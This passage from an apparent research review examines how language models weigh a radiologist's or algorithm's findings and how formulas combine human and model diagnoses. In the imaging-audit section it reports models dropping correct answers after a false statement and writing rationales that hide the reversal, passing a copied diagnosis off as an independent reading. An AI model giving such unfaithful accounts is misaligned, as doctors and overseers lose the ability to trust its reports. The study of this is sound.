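| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) | 0.063 |
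| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) | 0.0078 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) | 0.012 |

No model ever resisted the radiologist while deferring to the tool. The tool lost almost all its influence between the weakest model and the strongest, but the radiologist kept most of theirs.

Better image reading doesn't explain this, since Haiku 4.5 answered 90.0% of the questions correctly from the image alone and Opus 5 only 72.2%. A model received the tool's finding only if it called the tool, and Sonnet 5 did so in 8 of its 15 cases. Roy and colleagues scored the other seven as resistance, which partly explains Sonnet 5's result. Sonnet 5 accepted the false finding in three of the eight cases where it received it, or 37.5%. Counting only the cases where the model called the tool doesn't change Opus 5's figure.

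Opus 5 also doesn't seem to have judged the tool's findings on their merits. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one. True findings therefore probably corrected at most two of the five answers that Opus 5 got wrong by itself. Like GPT-5 with reasoning in the follow-up study, it seems to have resisted errors but missed corrections as a result.

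Adding an instruction to verify automated findings against the image lowered harmful acceptances from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5, though neither change was significant after adjustment. The researchers tested the instruction only on the tool's findings, although the models needed it more for the radiologist's findings.

The audit is a small pilot. Roy and colleagues stopped at 20 of a planned 251 cases, all four models come from one company, and the tool was a simulation that returned true or reversed answers on command. The results also depended on how the radiologist's statement was worded. Opus 5 gave up between 7 and 10 of its 13 correct answers across three versions. The direction of the difference is believable for these models, but the percentages could easily be off by 20 points.

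### Separating the label from the channel

The radiologist's finding differed from the tool's in more than its label. It arrived as prose instead of structured data, in the user's part of the conversation, and without the model having asked for it. Any of these could have made it more persuasive. Roy and colleagues propose adding the two missing combinations, which would give a two-by-two design. With the results for Opus 5 filled in, it looks like this:

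| | Arrives as tool output | Arrives as a message in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Credited to an algorithm** | 1 of 13 abandoned | No data |
| **Credited to a radiologist** | No data | 10 of 13 abandoned |

If only the label matters, the two cells in each row should match, and a radiologist's report that the model fetches with a tool should be about as persuasive as one in a message. If only the channel matters, the two cells in each column should match. Intermediate results would mean that both matter. The empty cells also describe ordinary situations in a hospital. In the lower left, an agent looks up the radiology report in the patient's record, and in the upper right, a doctor pastes a classifier's output into the chat.

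No study has tested these combinations of label and channel in radiology, but several have varied one or the other in other tasks. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) kept the channel fixed by putting everything in the text of the prompt. The four models it tested followed a wrong answer from nine human experts in 36.5% of reading questions, and the same wrong answer from nine other language models in 16.0%. In a second experiment, one expert and one language model gave opposite answers. The models rarely changed their own answer, but when they did, they sided with the expert 81 to 95% of the time, depending on the task. When a friend replaced the expert, models that changed their answer sided with the friend only 28 to 40% of the time. So the label alone can matter, and being an expert helps a source more than being human does.

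On arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis found the opposite preference. All nine models they tested adopted a wrong value more often when it came from a tool than when a user stated it. Every model was also more likely to accept a user's value when the user wrote "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is". The name of the tool made little difference. Perhaps the models have learned which source people usually rely on for each kind of question, such as calculators for sums and radiologists for scans. This would explain why the two results differ, but nobody has tested it directly.

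Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a note that credited a wrong trivia answer to "the verified source" with a wrong answer endorsed by a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The note overturned 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and most models deferred less to the user. In some of the models, the researchers then identified the pattern of activity that accompanied each kind of endorsement and subtracted it. In Qwen3.5, removing the "source" pattern cut agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and with the wrong user by 16.8. Removing the "user" pattern cut agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. Deference to a source and deference to a user are therefore partly separate, so training a model to defer less to users may not make it less likely to accept a classifier output marked as verified.

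### Reversals that the rationales left out

Roy and colleagues asked for a short rationale with every answer, then had another language model check whether the rationales for the abandoned answers mentioned any disagreement with the false finding. They grouped these rationales by model and condition. In ten of the eleven groups, no rationale mentioned a disagreement, and in the other, 2 of 13 did. Most of the rationales cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer.

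In one case, Opus 5 had to judge whether the lungs were overinflated, which flattens the diaphragm. It first answered correctly, writing that both halves of the diaphragm were normally domed, with "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After the radiologist's false statement, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour", "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". In this second rationale, Opus 5 disclosed that the radiologist had the same view, but not that it had described the same image in the opposite way before reading that view. A doctor would therefore take the rationale for a separate reading that confirmed the radiologist's. Content steering can likewise make a copied diagnosis look like an independent one.

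The researchers did not instruct the models to report conflicts, because they did not want to prompt disclosure. Models that were told to report conflicts might disclose them more often. The check also relies on a single language model's judgment, which no human validated.

Similar results from written questions make the finding more credible. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted option in 74 to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Since disclosure varies between models, developers may be able to improve it. In the imaging audit, though, the researchers could reliably detect a reversal only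 because they had stored the model's first answer.

### An agent that learns which tool to trust

Labels are only a rough guide to accuracy, and a model can learn from results instead. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent called TEA-CXA to choose between two AI tools that answer questions about chest X-rays, Google's MedGemma and the medical model Lingshu. The agent was Qwen2.5-VL, a small general-purpose model that reads images.

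The training method was *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to make them more likely. The agent attempted each question several times. In each attempt, it called the tools, read their answers and, if they disagreed, picked one to trust. Its instructions were to pick at random, so that it would not settle early on the tool with the longer explanations. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned up to 0.2. The program then made the agent more likely to repeat what it had done in its above-average attempts. Over many questions, the agent could learn which tool was more reliable for each type of question.

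On 618 multiple-choice questions, the trained agent scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone and 66.7% for MedGemma alone. Without the training, the same agent scored 69.3% when it combined the two tools, slightly worse than if it had always accepted Lingshu's answer.

Readers can calculate from the published percentages how each approach handled the disputes in which one of the tools was right. The questions came from three collections.

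| Collection | Disputes with one tool right | Always trusting Lingshu | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-Restruct | 26 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| SLAKE | 29 | 23 | 17 | 26 |
| OpenI | 119 | 59 | 62 | 67 |
| All | 174 | 98 (56%) | 94 (54%) | 111 (64%) |

The untrained agent's choices were barely better than chance. In one example, it chose Lingshu's detailed but wrong analysis, while the trained agent chose MedGemma's short, correct answer. Training helped most on SLAKE, where Lingshu was right in most disputes anyway. On OpenI, where the tools were about equally reliable, the trained agent picked the right one only 56% of the time. Perfect choices between the two tools would have scored about 82.5% overall, so the trained agent missed most of the possible gain.

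*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) objects that methods of this kind learn how much to trust a tool overall but not whether to trust a particular output. An agent may learn that a tool is usually right about fluid around the lungs and still be unable to notice when it is wrong about a given patient. Training also leaves the weighting implicit in the agent's internal parameters, so doctors have no list of weights to inspect.

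None of the sources in TEA-CXA were human. Extending it to radiologists would require many cases that record a given radiologist's opinion, the tool's output and the confirmed diagnosis. Most individual radiologists would supply far fewer such cases than a program, which can quickly answer any number of stored questions.

### What a claim of bias needs

Claude Sonnet 5 deferred to clinicians at very different rates in two studies, so a single rate is a poor description of a model. In the imaging audit, it gave up 13 of 15 correct answers after a radiologist's false statement. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 308 written exam questions, each accompanied by a clinician's answer. When that answer was wrong and came from a specialist, Sonnet 5 adopted it 14.9% of the time. The written questions had five options instead of two,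 and they gave the facts of the case in words, which may be easier to check than an image. Sonnet 5 yielded more in the audit even though it had already committed to an answer there, so the order of events doesn't explain the difference, and committing first doesn't protect a model by itself.

How often a model sides with the human also depends on who the human is. Sonnet 5 switched to the clinician's answer in 3.5% of disagreements with medical students and 14.4% of disagreements with specialists. Even a physician's country affected GPT-4o, which switched in 6.4% of disagreements with an American physician and 4.3% with a Cameroonian one.

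Reasons can sway a model far more than a claim of authority. When Zhu and colleagues challenged GPT-4o's correct answers, a bare claim of authority raised the share it abandoned from 1.2% to 3.8%, and a fabricated clinical argument raised it to 31.2%. An experiment that sets a radiologist's reasoned paragraph against a classifier's bare probability would therefore mostly measure the effect of the reasons.

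Whether stronger models follow a tool more than weaker ones do also depends on the task. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents that had a graph neural network as a tool, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. Stronger models adopted its output more completely than weaker ones, whereas in the imaging audit the strongest model almost ignored its tool.

How much a model should defer to a source depends partly on how well it would do without it, so a high rate of deference isn't necessarily a bias, either. On arithmetic problems that models almost never solved alone, Kawada and Kellis found that a slightly wrong answer from outside raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, probably because it was a better starting point than the model's own guess. On problems the models solved 76.3% of the time, the same kind of wrong answer cut accuracy to 22.4%. Treating a source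 the same way on every problem wasn't best for any of their nine models.

To show a bias towards humans or algorithms, an experiment has to use sources of known accuracy and change only the source's label, keeping the statement, the reasons and the channel the same. A hospital could run this test on its own system before relying on it. The 2024 betting experiment comes closest to this standard and is good evidence that the models it tested undervalued human experts on its six tasks. The rerun is equally good evidence that the result doesn't carry over to later models. The imaging audit supports a narrower warning, that an agent that resists a tool's wrong output may still accept the same error in a sentence that quotes a radiologist.

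## When the combined answer is worse than the algorithm alone

A hospital with a good classifier needs to know whether adding a language model on top of it would improve the final diagnosis. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested this on machines instead of patients. Seven recent models diagnosed faults from sensor data and then received a trained classifier's diagnosis based on the same data. In the main test, the classifier's diagnosis made the models much more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the classifier alone.

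An industrial study is relevant here because it isolates the combining step. Its classifier produced the errors, whereas in most of the medical experiments above the researchers wrote the wrong advice. Kim also knew the true fault in every case. Nobody has tested whether the results apply to medicine.

### Three calls for each case

The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use to test fault detection. It had 150 runs, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults, such as a sticking valve or the loss of a feed. For each run, the models received a description of the plant, a list of the six possible answers and a numerical summary of how far each of 52 variables strayed from its normal value and whether it drifted. Kim had trained the classifier, a standard statistical method called logistic regression, on 300 other runs.

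Each model diagnosed every run three times. The first prompt contained only the data, and the reply was the model's unaided answer. Kim then sent the identical prompt again. The third prompt added only the classifier's output, and the reply was the combined answer.

The repeat is necessary because a model can change its answer without any new information, even at the setting that should make it least random. Suppose a model abandons 12% of its correct answers after bad advice. If it also abandons 10% when someone simply asks again, the advice accounts for only about 2 percentage points. Kim therefore measures the effect of bad advice as

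share of correct answers that become wrong after the advice − share that become wrong on the repeat

In 99 cases, a model was right and the classifier was wrong. The models never gave the classifier's wrong answer when they repeated these cases without it in the prompt, but they gave it in 14 cases when the prompt included it, so including it almost certainly caused those errors.

### More accurate than the model, less accurate than the classifier

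| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaided models, on average | 64.67% |
| Combined answer, on average | 77.43% |
| Classifier alone | 83.33% |
| Selector oracle | 92.76% |

The *selector oracle* is the accuracy that would result from choosing the correct answer whenever the specialist or the algorithm gives it. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true fault, but it shows how much choosing perfectly between the two answers would improve accuracy.

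The classifier's verdict raised the models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.9), but the combined answer was still 5.9 points less accurate than the classifier alone (interval 0.7 to 12.0). A researcher who compared the combined answer only with the unaided model would have reported a success.

With seven models and 150 runs, there were 1,050 cases in all.

| Who was right beforehand | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
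|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the classifier | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The combined answer was right in 87 cases where the classifier was wrong, and wrong in 149 cases where the classifier was right. It therefore made 62 more errors than the classifier, which accounts for the 5.9-point gap in accuracy.

Most of the damage came from missed corrections, which occurred in 140 of 295 opportunities (47.5%). Harmful acceptances were rarer, occurring in 15 of 99 (15.2%). In the 394 cases where exactly one source was right, the models were correct in 61%, while always following the classifier would have been correct in 75%. The models would have matched the classifier overall if they had missed 78 corrections instead of 140.

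The 9.4-point gap between the classifier and the selector oracle is probably larger than usual. Kim considered only classifiers that made enough errors to study, and chose between two candidates by a rule that favoured the one whose errors the models could correct more often.

### Opposite habits with similar scores

The averages hide large differences between models. The unaided scores below follow from the published counts.

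| Model | Unaided accuracy | Combined accuracy | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 2 of 58 | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 16 of 25 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 17 of 46 | 4 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 24 of 46 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 28 of 58 | 0 of 15 |
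| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 38 of 47 | 0 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the classifier's advice, right or wrong, so its combined accuracy was almost the same as the classifier's. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the classifier's corrections. It was still as accurate as if it had always followed the classifier, because each was right in 15 of their disputes, but choosing correctly between the two answers every time would have raised its accuracy to 93.3%. A plant that used either model would have paid for two sources with almost no improvement in accuracy over using one.

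The average shortfall therefore comes from the other five models, each of which was less accurate than the classifier and rejected more than a third of the corrections it needed.

The least accurate model deferred most and the most accurate deferred least, which is reasonable because a model that reads the data badly has good reason to defer. But competence can't fully explain this. GLM-5.3 was barely better than Claude Sonnet 5 without help and still missed almost half of its corrections, and Sonnet 5 had deferred far less to specialists on written medical questions. The counts of harmful acceptances are also small, since each model had only 12 to 15 opportunities to make one.

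### Normal runs and faulty runs

The models and the classifier made mistakes on different kinds of cases. Of the 99 cases in which only the model was right, 94 were normal runs, where the classifier often raised a false alarm. Splitting the published counts by the true state of the plant gives the following accuracies.

| | Normal runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided models | 95.4% | 58.5% |
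| Classifier alone | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| Combined answer | 90.3% | 74.9% |

The combined answer removed most of the classifier's false alarms but named the right fault much less often. Which of the two is more accurate overall depends on the share of normal runs, which was a sixth in this test. If it had been more than about 26%, and the accuracies in the table had stayed the same, the combined answer would have been more accurate overall than the classifier. Above about 76%, the unaided models would have been more accurate than both.

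These thresholds are rough, because the test had only 25 normal runs. An engineer who expected mostly normal operation would also adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, which would narrow the models' advantage. But the thresholds do show that whether the combined answer is worse than the algorithm alone depends on the mix of cases. Most patients in a screening clinic are healthy, so a comparison on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients could favor the method that does worse there.

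### Attempts to close the gap

Kim tried three changes on the same 150 runs.

| Condition | Combined accuracy | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 77.4% | 47.5% | 15.2% |
| Instruction to decide which source the evidence supports | 76.1% | 54.6% | 6.1% |
| Same instruction, plus the model's earlier answer | 72.2% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Original prompt with a different classifier | 78.2% | 42.6% | 13.9% |

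The instruction was that both sources were fallible and that the models should not automatically defer to either. With it, the models relied less on the classifier but were no better at telling its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. The different classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was right in 84.0% of runs by itself, and the combined answer was still 5.7 percentage points less accurate.

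Showing the models their own earlier answer did the most harm. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 79.3% with the instruction alone to 65.3% with its earlier answer shown. The earlier advice to collect a model's answer first therefore needs a caveat, because a model may be less likely to change its answer when that answer is put back into the prompt. Kim placed the earlier answer just before the request for a decision, so its position may explain part of the effect.

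Raising the reasoning setting improved the four models' unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but the accuracy of the combined answer by only 2.2, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The models missed about half of their corrections at either setting. The combined answer was 6.3 points less accurate than the better source at the low setting and 4.2 points less accurate at the high one, though with only four models neither shortfall was significant. Claude Opus 5.5 typically produced no reasoning even at the high setting, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

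The prompt may have caused some of the missed corrections. It attributed the verdict to an "external diagnostic advisor", labelled it "not itself physical evidence" and omitted the advisor's accuracy. Kim acknowledges that the wording may have encouraged the models to discount the verdict. Models told that the advisor was right in 83% of runs might have accepted more corrections, but Kim did not test this.

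Other experiments have found the opposite failure, in which models rely too much on a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models on tools whose results the researchers had corrupted, and the models adopted the false result 68.0% of the time when it came from a web search. Prompts that told the models to verify results reduced this while largely preserving accuracy when the tool was right. Warnings may work well for models that rely too much on a source but make results worse for models that already rely on it too little. Anyone adding a warning to an aggregator should therefore first count how often it accepts wrong results and how often it rejects correct ones.

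### Results on bearings

Kim made the same comparison on vibration recordings from bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly, but the results were much less clear. Two collections of recordings gave 22 comparisons with enough classifier errors to be informative. The combined answer was significantly worse than the better source in three and significantly better in one. In the other 18, the interval for the difference included zero. The combined answer ranged from 25.0 points below the better source, with Claude Opus 5.5, to 15.9 points above it, with Qwen 3.8.

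On another dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, the combined answer scored below the better source in all 28 comparisons. The two classifiers made only three and six errors in 72 cases, so a language model could improve very little and might change many correct answers to wrong ones. Together, the bearing results show no dependable gain from adding a language model, but they don't show that it usually does harm. The evidence for a definite loss comes from the simulated plant.

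Only one change clearly made models harder to mislead, and Kim tested it on the Case Western recordings. Kim told the models that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a fault, and named a wrong one. When the models saw only a general summary of the vibrations, the advice overturned 34.1% of their correct diagnoses, after subtracting changes on the repeat. The rate fell to 9.5% when the prompt instead listed the frequencies at which each kind of defect makes a bearing vibrate, and how strongly the recording showed them. Both figures cover only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly in both versions, so better unaided accuracy doesn't explain the drop.

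The extra information in the helpful prompt seems to matter, because when Kim merely regrouped the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem, the models were no harder to mislead. On one of the other bearing collections, adding similar information cut the share of faulty bearings that models classified as healthy from 48.3% to 0.6%, but raised the share of healthy bearings that they classified as faulty from 26.1% to 87.5%.

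### The nearest medical studies

No medical study appears to have replicated the whole design, including the identical repeat and the count of missed corrections. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest and found small gains. It used records of 767 lung cancer patients from one hospital in Beijing. Classifiers estimated the probability that each patient's cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes, which it had in 104 patients. A language model then received that probability with the patient's data, and the researchers pooled five of its answers.

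Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random patient whose cancer has spread than to a random patient whose cancer has not. Random guessing would score 0.5. One classifier scored 0.752 and GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.749, while the two together scored 0.781. Pooling gave the higher AUC in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, classifier and pooling method, but only 14 of the gains were statistically significant, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

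The design differs from Kim's in ways that could explain the better result. The models received a probability instead of only a verdict, and the prompt told them how common the spread was. AUC also measures how well a method ranks patients, so it doesn't show how often the model rejected a correct diagnosis. The researchers didn't compare their method with a simple average of the two probabilities. Averaging two imperfect predictions often helps by itself, so the model's judgment about when to trust the classifier may have contributed little to the gain.

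An earlier version of the study, *The Power of Combining Data and Knowledge* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tried GPT-3.5 on the same patients and produced combinations that were worse than the algorithm alone. With the average of GPT-3.5's answers, one classifier's AUC fell from 0.749 to 0.722. GPT-4o tended to repeat the classifier's number, so combining the two changed almost nothing. GPT-4o improved on the classifiers when the prompt told it to make its own estimate first and the researchers pooled three answers.

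This seems to conflict with Kim's finding that reminding a model of its own answer did harm. Perhaps both prompts shifted weight from the classifier to the model. That shift could help GPT-4o, which had been giving its own view too little weight, but not most of Kim's models, which had already been giving theirs too much.

In medical imaging, a weak aggregator can be less accurate than the best tool it combines. Huai and colleagues also added their untrained chest X-ray agent's own reading of the image to the answers of its two tools. The agent alone was right only 52.4% of the time, and the three together scored 67.6%, compared with 70.2% for the better tool. *CXRAgent* (2025) similarly reports that adding a tool's unverified output sometimes made X-ray diagnosis less accurate, and that checking the output against the image helped.

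Training on confirmed diagnoses can make the combined answer better than the algorithm alone. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained an agent on X-rays with six imperfect tools, rewarding it for overruling the majority of the tools when the majority was wrong and penalising it for doing so when the majority was right. The agent averaged 82.2% accuracy on six collections, against 74.7% for the best single tool and 77.6% for a majority vote. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a trained rule for combining a language model with a ranking algorithm put the right disease first in 21.8% of cases, compared with 16.6% for the language model alone and 12.2% for the algorithm alone.

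Even choosing perfectly between the two sources sometimes adds little accuracy. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a classifier was right about 82.3% of 300 patients, and the selector oracle reached only 85.3%. For nine patients, only the language model was right, and for 51, only the classifier was. A model that kept its own correct answers and missed corrections at the rates from the chemical plant would correct about 8 of the classifier's errors but get about 24 patients wrong that the classifier got right. Choosing a source for each patient based on the classifier's confidence did no better than using the classifier alone.

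## Weights learned from past accuracy

A hospital could combine the opinions with a formula, as Meehl and Dawes recommended for clinical evidence, instead of asking a language model to weigh them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each model only listed its five most probable diagnoses, and simple arithmetic produced the combined list.

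The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post cases for other doctors to solve. About 3,700 physicians, more than half of them residents, had answered the cases. The models received each case without any physician's answer, so content steering could not occur.

### How the formula works

Before a formula can add up votes for "HIV disease" and "HIV infection", a program has to establish that they mean the same thing. Zöller and colleagues mapped every answer to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each concept an identification number and lists its synonyms. Their program standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an entry with exactly the same words. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the program picked the entry closest in meaning. When tested on diagnoses that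 already had an exact match, this second method chose the same code 99.4% of the time, but those diagnoses were easier to match than the ones that needed it. Comparing codes also misses partial agreement, so a physician's "pneumonia" and a model's "bacterial pneumonia" would probably count as different diagnoses.

Each diagnosis then scores 1 divided by its rank on a source's list, so first place is worth 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. The formula multiplies each score by the source's weight and adds up the results across sources.

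Every source starts with a weight of 1. After each training case, a source that got the case right gains weight equal to the fraction of sources that got it wrong. In a group of three, a source that is right alone gains 2/3, two sources that are right together gain 1/3 each, and a case that all three solve changes nothing. A source's weight therefore reflects how often it was right when others were wrong, rather than its overall accuracy. Many physicians had answered only a few cases, so all physicians share one weight, and the formula can't give a good diagnostician more weight than a careless one.

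The researchers divided the cases into five parts, learned the weights on one part and tested them on the other four. They did this with each part in turn, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the 50 results.

Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.4 lists diagnoses A, B and C, and a model with a weight of 0.6 lists B, D and A. The last column adds a second physician, also with a weight of 0.4, who names only A.

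| Diagnosis | Points from the physician | Points from the model | Total | Total with the second physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B wins at first, partly because the first physician ranked it second. If that physician had left B out, A and B would have tied. Adding the second physician's opinion reverses the result. Since another opinion costs money, Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for one only when the first physician and the models disagree, or when confidence is low.

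### Why different errors help

Adding one physician improved the results of all five models, although four of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding a model to a group of physicians also helped in nearly every comparison, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved the results slightly.

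A weaker source can add to a stronger one if it gets different cases right. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, an individual physician named the correct diagnosis, usually in first place. The best model listed the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases and the physicians did so in 51%. Because a physician was right in about a tenth of all cases where that model was wrong, the selector oracle for the two was about 76%. It would have stayed at 66% if the second source had been a model with the same accuracy and the same mistakes as the first.

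Sources that err for different reasons also help a vote because they seldom choose the same wrong diagnosis from the more than 83,000 disorders in SNOMED CT, so the correct diagnosis collects more points. A physician and a model rarely shared a wrong first choice, while two models did so much more often.

Learned weights usually did better than equal weights, but mixed groups with equal weights still generally outperformed individual physicians and models, as Dawes's work would suggest.

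All five models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably miss fewer diagnoses and leave less for a physician to add. The gain from adding physicians was already smallest for the best of the five. The models always gave five diagnoses, while physicians could give just one, so the physicians had fewer chances to include the right one. The platform's editors may prefer instructive cases to routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

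### When the heavier source always wins

Fixed weights help much less when there are only two sources and each gives a single answer. If the model has a weight of 0.6 and the physician 0.4, the combined answer is always the model's. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same effect. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) note in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* that a weighted vote between two predictors can never improve on their accuracy.

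In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, for example, ChatGPT and Claude agreed on 170 of 234 chest X-rays and were right about 132 of them. Claude alone was right about 180 of the 234 (76.9%), which implies that it was right about 48 of the 64 on which the models disagreed. A vote between the two that gave Claude the larger weight would always follow Claude, so it would also score 76.9%. The published figure of 77.6% for the models' consensus is higher only because it leaves out the 64 disputed X-rays.

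A formula needs information about the case, such as how sure each source is, to outperform the more heavily weighted source. Ranks provide a little of this information, and probabilities provide more. With ranks, if the physician names only A and the model lists B first and A second, A wins by 0.7 to 0.6 because it also gets credit for being second on the model's list.

### Combining a probability with a track record

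Kerrigan and colleagues combine a classifier's probabilities with a label from a person who gives no probability at all. They describe the person with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often people give each label for each true answer. Bayes's rule then gives

combined probability of a diagnosis ∝ classifier's probability for it × how often people give this label when it is true

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 100%.

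When there are only two possible answers, this is the likelihood-ratio calculation from the beginning of the report, where the radiologist had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the classifier's, the combined probabilities of disease are as follows.

| Classifier's probability of disease | If the radiologist clears the patient | If the radiologist reports disease |
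|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 47% |
| 60% | 25% | 92% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

The radiologist's track record is the same in every row, but whose opinion prevails in a disagreement depends on the classifier's probability of disease. If the radiologist clears the patient, that opinion prevails when the classifier's probability is 60%, but not when it is 95%. This radiologist's opinion decides the answer whenever the probability is between 11% and 82%.

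Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of everyday images, with labels from people recruited online. On one, the people were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10%, and the combination 2.85%. On the other, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%, in the same order. A version that used the classifier's labels without its probabilities failed to produce a useful combination on the first collection.

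The method needed as few as ten images with known answers because it starts by assuming that people usually give the right label, and uses the images only to adjust that assumption. A hospital couldn't rely on so few images for a rare disease, which might not appear in any of them.

The classifier's probabilities also need to be calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident, the combination uses its label too often when it disagrees with the person, and the combined error rate approaches the classifier's own. Underconfidence has the opposite effect, moving the error rate toward the person's. Two classifiers that give identical labels can therefore produce combinations with different accuracy.

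For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers then measured how accurate pairs of one person and one classifier were with different kinds of information.

| Information used besides the two labels | Accuracy, least distorted images | Accuracy, most distorted images |
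|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Typical errors of people and classifiers | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| The person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| All three | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The person's confidence, which a hospital could collect with one extra question, helped about as much as the record of typical errors. The classifier's probabilities helped most, probably because they cover all 16 categories, not just the chosen one.

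Steyvers and colleagues also estimated that the correlation between judgments was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers. Despite this lower correlation, a mixed pair outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when the person and the classifier were fairly close in accuracy. If language models become much better than physicians at diagnosis, adding a second model may help more than adding a physician, even though the models' errors are more alike.

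### Shared evidence and private knowledge

Kerrigan and colleagues' formula assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's label and the classifier's probabilities are independent. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that combining the two can double-count evidence they share. This happens, for example, when the classifier already extracts everything a scan contains and the radiologist looks only at that scan.

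A better classifier can therefore make the combination worse. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions, using programs in place of human experts. When the simulated expert knew only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, the best-calibrated classifier produced the best combination. When the simulated expert used the same image as the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier, presumably because its errors in confidence offset the double counting. The formula is thus better suited to physicians who have examined the patient than to those who have only read the same scan as the classifier.

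Using confidence doesn't remove all the risk either. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial deterministic rule for combining calibrated confidences can guarantee doing at least as well as the *worse* source. A combination that improves accuracy in one hospital might reduce it in another where the sources' errors overlap differently.

### Learning to defer

Another approach is to choose one source for each case. In *learning to defer*, a program called a rejector decides whether to use the classifier's answer or pass the case to an expert. If all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on such a case exceeds the classifier's probability for its top answer. For example, if experts are right about 80% of similar scans, the rejector should send them a scan when the classifier's top answer has a probability of 70%, but use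 the classifier's answer when that probability is 90%. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train the classifier and rejector from examples of an expert's decisions.

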